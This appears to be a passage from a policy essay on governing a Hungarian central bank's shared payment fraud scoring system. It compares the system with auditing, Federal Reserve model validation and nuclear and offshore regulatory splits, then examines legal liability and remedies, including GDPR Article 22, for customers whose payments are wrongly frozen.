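Having an outside expert check the KVR would reduce the problem of self-review, but the banks' reports would still go to a company that their inspector owns, and that conflict needs a separate remedy.

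### How auditors and banks handle self-review

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars an audit firm from keeping an audit client's books, designing its financial systems or valuing its assets. An auditor who had designed the accounting system would later have to decide whether its figures were reliable. The Act also requires the lead partner to hand the audit over to someone else after five years.

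These rules apply even to honest auditors, because investors can't tell which auditors are honest. The profession's code also warns auditors against promoting a client's position, which is close to the promotion conflict. The MNB could not audit the KVR under these standards.

Banks follow a milder principle for their own models. People outside the team that built a model must challenge it, but they may work for the same bank. American regulators set out this principle in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, which they replaced on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". The challengers need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

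The guidance also covers models that a bank gets from someone else. Even if the supplier won't reveal the code, the bank should understand how the model works, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and keep comparing its output with what happens. This reasoning doesn't depend on the supplier being a private company, so a bank that followed it would check a detector from its supervisor as carefully as one from a vendor.

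However, the 2026 guidance is quite weak. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a neural network that scores payments but not an AI agent that investigates the resulting alerts. The regulators plan to ask for information about such systems, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

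### Does any supervisor follow its own rule?

The Federal Reserve judges its own stress-test models, up to a point. Under its *Stress Testing Policy Statement*, a separate unit validates the models, and its staff do not report to the developers. A council of outside academics also meets Fed officials twice a year and sees confidential documents about selected models.

Independent reviewers have tested how well this works. The Fed's inspector general compared its practice with SR 11-7, which the Fed expected its own staff to follow. The resulting report, Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), found that:

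- validators had been unable to check changes that developers made late in the annual cycle, so a model could pass its review and then change before it was used on the banks
- the Fed's inventory of its models lacked details that the guidance required or considered useful
- validation reports did not make clear to managers what the validators had been unable to check.

The Fed generally agreed with the recommendations. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Fed "has not always followed its own guidance or principles", as the ABA Banking Journal (2016) reported. The GAO also criticised the Fed for not examining how choices in the individual models affected the overall result. Two of its recommendations on this kind of risk were still open in June 2021, according to Reg Report's *GAO includes written comms with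 banks on alternative data* (2021).

The problem extended beyond stress tests. After examining two other models that the Fed uses in supervision, the inspector general recommended a formal system for tracking what validators found and who was responsible for fixing it (Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects* (2022)). Even an independent validator can achieve little if nobody records whether the developers fixed the faults.

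The Fed still has a better record than the other supervisors in the table that made firms use tools the supervisors had built. It wrote a standard, and two outside bodies checked it against that standard and published the gaps. The main weakness is that the validators only advise. The director of the Fed's supervision division approves every model after hearing from both validators and developers.

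The public comment process that the Fed adopted in September 2026 adds a third group of reviewers. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the proposal behind this process would require the Fed to answer comments before using a material change to a model. A change would count as material if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1.

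Neither the MNB nor India's Reserve Bank appears to hold its own tool to a similar standard.

### Two agencies that Washington split

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible under American law for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and licensing reactors. In 1972 it held hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core in an accident, and researchers from its own laboratories testified that they had doubts about its safety criteria. Congress abolished the AEC two years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and another agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over development.

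The split left the NRC with no reactors to promote, and the law gave it a research office so that it could check the industry's claims. Attitudes at the NRC did not change immediately, partly because many of its people had come from the AEC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

Critics later argued that a safety regulator may become too cautious, because it takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for electricity. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. A body that only validated fraud detectors might similarly reject useful ones, because nobody would blame it for the frauds those detectors could have stopped.

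The second agency, the Minerals Management Service, was created in 1982. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and inspected their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in April 2010, the Interior Department divided these jobs among three bodies. It first ordered the split in May 2010, before anyone had finished investigating whether the agency's structure was to blame, and completed it in 2011. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by an environmental group, nonetheless credits an independent commission with the idea.

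On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, put leasing and safety back together in a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures, and that having two bureaus needlessly duplicated managers and computer systems. The order keeps the stricter safety rules that followed the disaster. Environmental groups told the Associated Press (2026) that the merger would repeat the old agency's troubles, which they blamed on regulators being too close to the industry.

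The department's argument about duplication is reasonable. Its argument about the causes of the disaster is weaker, since safety inspectors exist to catch companies' operational failures. The department also accepts in the order that conflicting functions should be separated, because it keeps revenue collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest. It promises that the merger will help deliver "energy dominance". A single director will now be responsible both for leasing the seabed and for how strictly about 12,000 inspections a year are carried out.

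The two cases show that a split lasts longer when Congress makes it by statute. Congress divided the AEC that way, and the division has survived for more than 50 years. One interior secretary divided the minerals agency by order, and another reversed most of that division by order, without a vote in Congress. In both periods, the two offshore bureaus also answered to the same department, which wanted oil production as well as safety. Neither case shows that a split prevented accidents, because serious accidents are too rare to compare the years before and after.

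### The case for letting builders judge

The people who built a fraud model know which signals it relies on, what went wrong in earlier versions and which test results look suspiciously good. An outsider could spend months learning this and still miss a fault that a developer would spot quickly.

Qualified outsiders are also scarce. The Fed's inspector general found that even the Fed depended on a small pool of specialists to review certain models. Hungary has far fewer people who understand both payment fraud and machine learning, and many of them probably work for the MNB, GIRO or the banks. If the best of them moved to a validation body, the KVR might get worse. Half a century after the split, the NRC still commissions research from Energy Department laboratories.

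Separation can also be too slow for an urgent update. In urgent cases, the American guidance already lets a bank use a model before anyone has validated it, provided the bank limits the model's use or watches it more closely. An operator could do the same and have the update checked a few weeks later.

The usual alternative is a private tester, but it also has a conflict of interest if the firms it tests pay it. Enron paid Andersen, its auditor, and AI companies will pay their auditors under the White House accord.

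An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to reduce this conflict. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The auditors were private in both groups, so the difference came from who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone rechecked their readings.

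The builders' expertise is therefore a good reason to have them explain the model and answer criticism during testing, but not to let them decide alone whether the results are good enough or whether anyone else may see them.

### What would help

Moving the tool to a separate company helps only if the supervisor gives up control, which the MNB has not done with GIRO. Control depends as much on who appoints the managers and provides the money as on who owns the shares. OFHEO was formally separate too, but its yearly budget left it open to political pressure.

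If the banks owned the tool, the supervisor would no longer have a reason to defend it, but the banks would bring a bias of their own. As long as customers bear most of the losses, banks might prefer a cheap detector that rarely inconveniences anyone. Giving consumer groups seats on the board would partly correct for this. The operator could also follow NASA's example and train the model on banks' fraud reports without giving inspectors versions that identify the bank.

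Outside validation with published results is the most useful remedy, and it doesn't require reorganising anything. For the KVR, a university group or another country's central bank could take 2,000 confirmed frauds and calculate the share that scored below 50, 70 and 90. If the true miss rate at one of those thresholds were 20%, a random sample of that size would estimate it to within about two percentage points. The sample would have to include frauds that banks stopped because of a high score, or the miss rate would be overstated. The validator would also need a sample of legitimate payments to calculate the false alarm rate.

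A fraudster would learn almost nothing from the publication of these rates about how to lower a score. The contract should let the validator publish without the supervisor's approval, because a supervisor that can suppress a bad result still has the conflict of interest that the validation was supposed to remove. Somebody other than the MNB or GIRO should choose the validator.

A supervisor could also accredit tools, as Ofcom will, instead of building one, so that it has no product of its own to defend. Accreditation suits detectors of illegal images, which several companies can build independently. It is harder to apply to the KVR, because a vendor without the pooled payment data can't compete with GIRO. A clearing company could hold the data and let several approved developers build scores from it, but this would be expensive and would give more people access to sensitive information.

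Finally, the law could let a firm use another tool that performs at least as well. A Hungarian bank would still have to send its data, so the pool would stay complete, but it could rely on a different score. Firms might then choose the most lenient tool. International banking rules let large banks calculate their capital requirements with their own approved models, but regulators worried that the results varied too much. In 2017 they agreed that the risk-weighted assets from these models could not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method.

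A firm would also have to show that its tool is equivalent to the official one, and it would be uncomfortable for the supervisor that built the official tool to judge this. Parrillo's interviews suggest that many banks would not ask to use their own tool. The right to use an equivalent tool would be much more useful if an outside validator ran both tools on the same cases and any tool that matched the official one qualified automatically. The supervisor would then have to publish the official tool's error rates so that firms knew what they had to match.

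## Who answers when the tool is wrong

An outside validator can measure how often a fraud score is wrong, but the people harmed by its errors still need someone to put their cases right. Anna, an invented customer of a Hungarian bank, is staying at a hotel in Vienna. On Friday evening she uses her new phone to send 1.2 million forints, most of her balance, to a landlord she has never paid before. The central fraud filter (KVR) scores the payment 94 out of 100, and her bank holds it and freezes her account while it investigates. On Tuesday the bank accepts that the payment was honest, but by then the landlord has let the flat to somebody else and Anna has missed two bills.

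She could complain to the bank, to GIRO, which runs the filter, or to the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB), which owns GIRO and supervises the bank. She could also go to court.

### The bank

Supervisors usually hold the bank responsible. GIRO's terms leave the decision on each payment to the bank, and supervisors in India and Singapore have told firms that they remain accountable for AI that someone else built. This is reasonable because Anna has a contract with her bank, which chose the threshold and could have phoned her before freezing the account. Also, if responsibility passed to GIRO whenever a score was involved, banks would have little reason to check anything.

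But the bank can explain only why it freezes accounts at 94, not why Anna's payment scored 94. It can't tell her whether the phone, the hotel or the landlord was the main cause, so she can't avoid the same trouble next month. If it compensates her, it can't recover the money from GIRO, which accepts no liability for wrong scores. Normally, a firm that pays for a supplier's mistakes can demand a better product or change supplier, so the supplier has a reason to improve. A Hungarian bank can do neither, and the people who could fix the model bear none of the cost of a bad score.

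Ignoring the score is risky too. If the bank lets through a payment that scored 94 and it turns out to be fraudulent, an inspector or judge will read the bank's records knowing how the case ended. If the bank stops an honest payment instead, its records show only that it followed its supervisor's score. The MNB's proposals to make banks refund impersonation victims would give the bank another reason to stop payments.

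Anna may not get much further by complaining outside the bank. The MNB, Hungary's central bank, runs the Financial Arbitration Board, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. In India, the banking ombudsman is a Reserve Bank official. Both handle complaints about the bank's conduct, and neither is an obvious place to challenge a model that belongs to the central bank's subsidiary.

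### Suing a supervisor

Many countries protect supervisors from claims for damages. The rules in India, Britain and the United States differ in how much carelessness they forgive.

| | The protection | Its main limits |
|---|---|---|
| India | The Banking Regulation Act 1949 bars suits against the government, the Reserve Bank and their officers for anything done in good faith under the Act | Bad faith; high courts can still review official decisions |
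| Britain | The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 protects the Financial Conduct Authority from damages for acts in the discharge of its functions | Bad faith; breaches of human rights law |
| United States | The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims against the government, but not over a "discretionary function" | Breaches of a mandatory rule; choices that don't involve public policy |

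Good faith is a low standard in India. Under the General Clauses Act, an act done honestly is done in good faith, even if it is negligent. An official who carelessly approved a badly trained model would therefore be protected, unless they knew the model was bad.

British law requires anyone suing a financial regulator to show bad faith, which is very hard to prove. After the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991, its liquidators and depositors sued the Bank of England, its supervisor, for knowingly or recklessly failing to protect depositors. They abandoned the case in 2005, after 12 years. Someone with a complaint about the Financial Conduct Authority can go to an independent commissioner, who can recommend a payment but can't order one.

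In the United States, the exception to government liability depends on the kind of decision an official made. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without the test data that regulations required. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because an official who must follow a specific rule has no discretion. If the official had a choice, courts then ask whether it was the kind that involves public policy. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), regulators had advised a savings association on hiring managers and running its business, and a shareholder blamed them for the association's losses. The Court held that the exception covered even these day-to-day decisions because they served regulatory policy.

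These protections have a sensible purpose. If every depositor could sue over a failed bank, taxpayers would in effect insure all banks, and supervisors might act mainly to avoid lawsuits. Also, when a supervisor misses a fraud at a bank, it has usually failed to stop someone else's wrongdoing rather than caused the loss itself.

### When the supervisor is also the supplier

That last reason is much weaker for a supervisor that supplies a tool. If the KVR wrongly gives Anna's payment a bad score, the central bank's own subsidiary has made the mistake. A legislature that protected a supervisor from claims about its oversight may never have considered claims about the supervisor's software.

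*Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955) is a useful American precedent. The Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep it working. In *Gaubert*, the Supreme Court said that the discretionary function exception, which shields the government from suits over policy choices, would not cover a crash caused by a bank regulator driving carelessly on official business, because careless driving isn't a policy choice.

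If an American regulator ran a system like the KVR, its decision to build the system would surely count as policy, and so might its choice of how to balance missed frauds against false alarms. Failing to notice that a data feed had broken would be closer to neglecting the lighthouse. *Berkovitz* suggests that a law could make the operator answerable by requiring specific tests before each update. An operator that skipped them could not claim to have used its discretion.

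Anna could still lose because American law also bars claims that arise from misrepresentation by the government. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court applied this bar to a couple who had overpaid for a house after a federal agency carelessly appraised it. A judge might think a wrong fraud score resembles a wrong appraisal more than a broken lighthouse.

In India, the 1949 Act's protection doesn't name the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, the subsidiary that built MuleHunter. The company could argue that it was acting for the Reserve Bank, but a court would have to decide whether giving banks software counts as something done under the Act. In Britain, immunity would depend on whether running the tool was one of the supervisor's functions. A law that made it one, perhaps to give the tool a clear legal basis, could also extend the supervisor's immunity to the tool, unless Parliament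 excluded it.

EU law lets member states protect their supervisors from some damages claims. In *Peter Paul* (2004), the EU Court of Justice accepted a German rule that prevented depositors from claiming damages for poor banking supervision. But that case was about oversight, and EU data protection law separately entitles people to compensation from whoever unlawfully processes their data, including a public body.

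A supervisor that risks lawsuits only when it supplies a tool may stop supplying one, and small banks would lose a detector they couldn't afford to build. This is a fair objection to holding suppliers liable, but a limit on damages would address it better than full immunity, because the supervisor would still pay something for its mistakes.

### "We did what we were told"

A firm that used a faulty tool on government orders might expect its orders to protect it. The best-known defence of this kind in American law comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict. The Supreme Court accepted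 by five votes to four that contractors have such a defence, and sent the case back to the appeals court. It held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the government had chosen the design, and that suing the contractor would indirectly challenge a decision the discretionary function exception protects.

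The Supreme Court refused to widen the defence in April 2026. In *Hencely v. Fluor*, a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber on an American base in Afghanistan sued Fluor, the contractor that had employed the bomber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that the lawsuit could continue, because *Boyle* covers what the government directed a contractor to do, and Fluor had allegedly failed to follow the government's instructions. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* quotes a passage explaining that a contractor not protected by statute ordinarily has a constitutional defence only when it is "being sued precisely for accomplishing what the Federal Government requested".

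*Boyle* would be little use to Anna's bank even in the United States, because the bank supplies nothing to the government. The ruling might help a company that builds a detector for a supervisor, as ASI did for the Home Office. But a contract that asks for a 94% detection rate and leaves the design to the company is hardly a precise specification. The third condition is the most useful to borrow. If a law protected banks that follow an official score, it should protect only those that report the faults they find, so that banks have a reason to report them.

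Following a regulator's standard usually doesn't excuse a firm in ordinary American product cases. A jury can treat compliance as evidence that a product was safe enough and still find the product defective, because the standard may be only a minimum. Federal law sometimes bars such claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a patient's claim over a catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a detailed review. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a lawsuit over a drug's warning label by a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection, although the same agency had approved the label.

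Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, a producer can escape liability if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. An official's urging would not be enough. Firms whose supervisor presses them to use a tool without requiring it are therefore in the worst position, because they can't tell a court that they had to use it. The directive wouldn't help Anna in any case, since it covers injury and damage to property or data, and she lost a flat she had hoped to rent.

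### When a score is a decision

Anna's best legal argument against GIRO comes from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) applied Article 22 to credit scores in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

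A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions. In the judgment, CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court checked three conditions:

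- **There must be a decision.** The Court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone.
- **It must be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's score was.
- **It must affect the person significantly.** The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

SCHUFA was therefore making an automated decision itself when it produced a score that banks relied on heavily. Anna's problem is very close to the gap in protection that the CJEU said would otherwise exist. The agency would not have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't have the information.

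No court appears to have applied the ruling to a central bank's fraud score, but there would be a serious argument for doing so. GIRO's system scores payments rather than people, but it uses a customer's location, device and behaviour, so it probably counts as profiling. The calculation takes half a second, and no person takes part in it. The third condition is the difficult one, because the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the score in that case (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If Anna's bank nearly always freezes accounts at 94, GIRO has in effect decided. If another bank treats 94 as one sign among many and often lets such payments through, the same score may not be a decision. A short delay to a small payment would probably not be significant enough either.

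The more the MNB presses banks to follow the scores, the stronger the argument that its own subsidiary is making the decisions.

A bank can't escape Article 22 just by having an employee confirm what the computer proposes. The employee has to be able to reach a different conclusion. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a principle against "rubber-stamping" in national court rulings.

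Even if the KVR's scores are decisions, they may be lawful. Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as an example. Hungary's payment services act requires the scoring, so it probably authorises it in this sense. But the CJEU held that such a law must also contain safeguards, including measures to minimise errors and the right to have a person look at the case, to give one's side and to challenge the decision. A Hungarian court would therefore have to consider whether Anna has these rights in practice, since a right to complain to her bank would do little to protect her if only GIRO can find the mistake.

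Anna would also be entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that people can ask how a company used their data to reach the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much to release. GIRO would have a better reason than a credit agency to withhold details, because fraudsters could ask for them too, and the GDPR lets national laws restrict access to prevent crime. A data protection authority could still check GIRO's explanation on Anna's behalf.

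Courts and regulators have since acted on the SCHUFA ruling. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that a court in Bamberg banned SCHUFA from scoring one claimant entirely automatically and awarded €1,000 in damages. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred another agency, KSV1870, from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Both cases involved private credit agencies, which can't cite a law requiring them to produce scores.

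The EU may amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. In *The Digital Omnibus*, the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that dropped a plan to weaken the article. A later draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This would help Anna's bank more than GIRO, whose scores rest on a statute. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, member states agreed their position in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet settled its own.

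### The AI Act's exemption for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act protects Anna less. Its strictest rules for permitted systems, which require human oversight and documented accuracy, apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. People affected by most systems on the list also have a right to an explanation. The list includes AI that judges whether someone is creditworthy, but exempts AI for detecting financial fraud. That exemption excludes the KVR, which probably wouldn't fall under the entry anyway because it doesn't judge creditworthiness.

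The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, limits the fraud detection exemption to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud. Such a system stays exempt even if a lender later uses its output to assess creditworthiness. Systems for detecting money laundering don't qualify, because the Commission treats laundering as separate from financial fraud, but they are high-risk only if they are linked to credit assessment. A detector of mule accounts would therefore usually escape the high-risk rules whether it was classed as a tool for detecting fraud or money laundering.

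Other people wrongly suspected of fraud get more protection. The European Commission would treat an AI system as high-risk if it flagged sickness benefit applications for possible fraud, even if an official made the final decision, because a flag can delay the money. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that there is also no equivalent exemption for AI that assesses risk or sets prices in life and health insurance. A frozen bank account can do as much harm as a delayed benefit, so the difference is hard to justify by the effect on the person. The best argument for the difference is that an operator under fewer formal requirements can respond to a new fraud more quickly.

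The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) that the Council gave those amendments final approval in June. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, says the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

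### What would have helped Anna

She first needed to know whom to ask. The bank's message about the frozen account should have named the KVR and given a contact at GIRO with the power to correct a score. American credit reporting law already requires a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report to tell them which agency supplied it. For a shared fraud score, the operator should have to answer for the score and the bank for the decision to freeze, without either sending the customer to the other.

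She also needed reasons she could act on. "New phone, unfamiliar location, first payment to this account" would have been enough for her to send a hotel receipt and the rental contract. Giving her these reasons would reveal little to fraudsters, because Hungary's official gazette has already published the list of data that banks send, and GIRO could still keep the weights secret.

A deadline matters more for a frozen account than for most data errors. The GDPR generally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request for correction, or up to three if the case is complicated, and by then Anna would have missed her rent as well. Someone at the bank should have had to look at her case within a working day. India's final rules on debit holds give a bank seven days to decide after the customer explains, which is still a long time to go without wages.

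The correction must also reach everyone who received the mistake. If Anna's bank reported her payment as suspected fraud, GIRO may keep the report for three years and use it to train the model. Unfreezing her account does not correct that record. The GDPR already requires an organisation that corrects data to tell those it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. GIRO should correct its records, tell any bank that received the score, and relabel the case before it next trains the model.

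If the dispute goes to court, published error rates would help Anna show that a high score is weak evidence. Without them, she has to challenge a system whose operator holds all the information about its faults. Sub-postmasters at the state-owned British Post Office faced this problem. Its Horizon accounting software wrongly showed money missing from branches, and courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters based on its data, most of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself. English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants had no good way to get that evidence. The Reserve Bank of India's refusal to release figures on MuleHunter would leave an Indian customer in the same position.

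Finally, customers whose payments are wrongly stopped should be compensated, which would also change how banks use the scores. Suppose a bank has to refund fraud victims an average of 1.6 million forints each, and holding a payment costs it 10,000 forints in staff time. The bank saves money by holding any group of payments in which more than 1 in 160 is fraudulent, even if nearly all the customers it stops are honest. If it also had to pay each wrongly stopped customer 100,000 forints, holding would save money only if more than about 1 in 15 was fraudulent. The bank should be able to recover part of that compensation from GIRO when the score caused the mistake. This would give GIRO, the only party that can correct the model, a financial reason to prevent avoidable mistakes.
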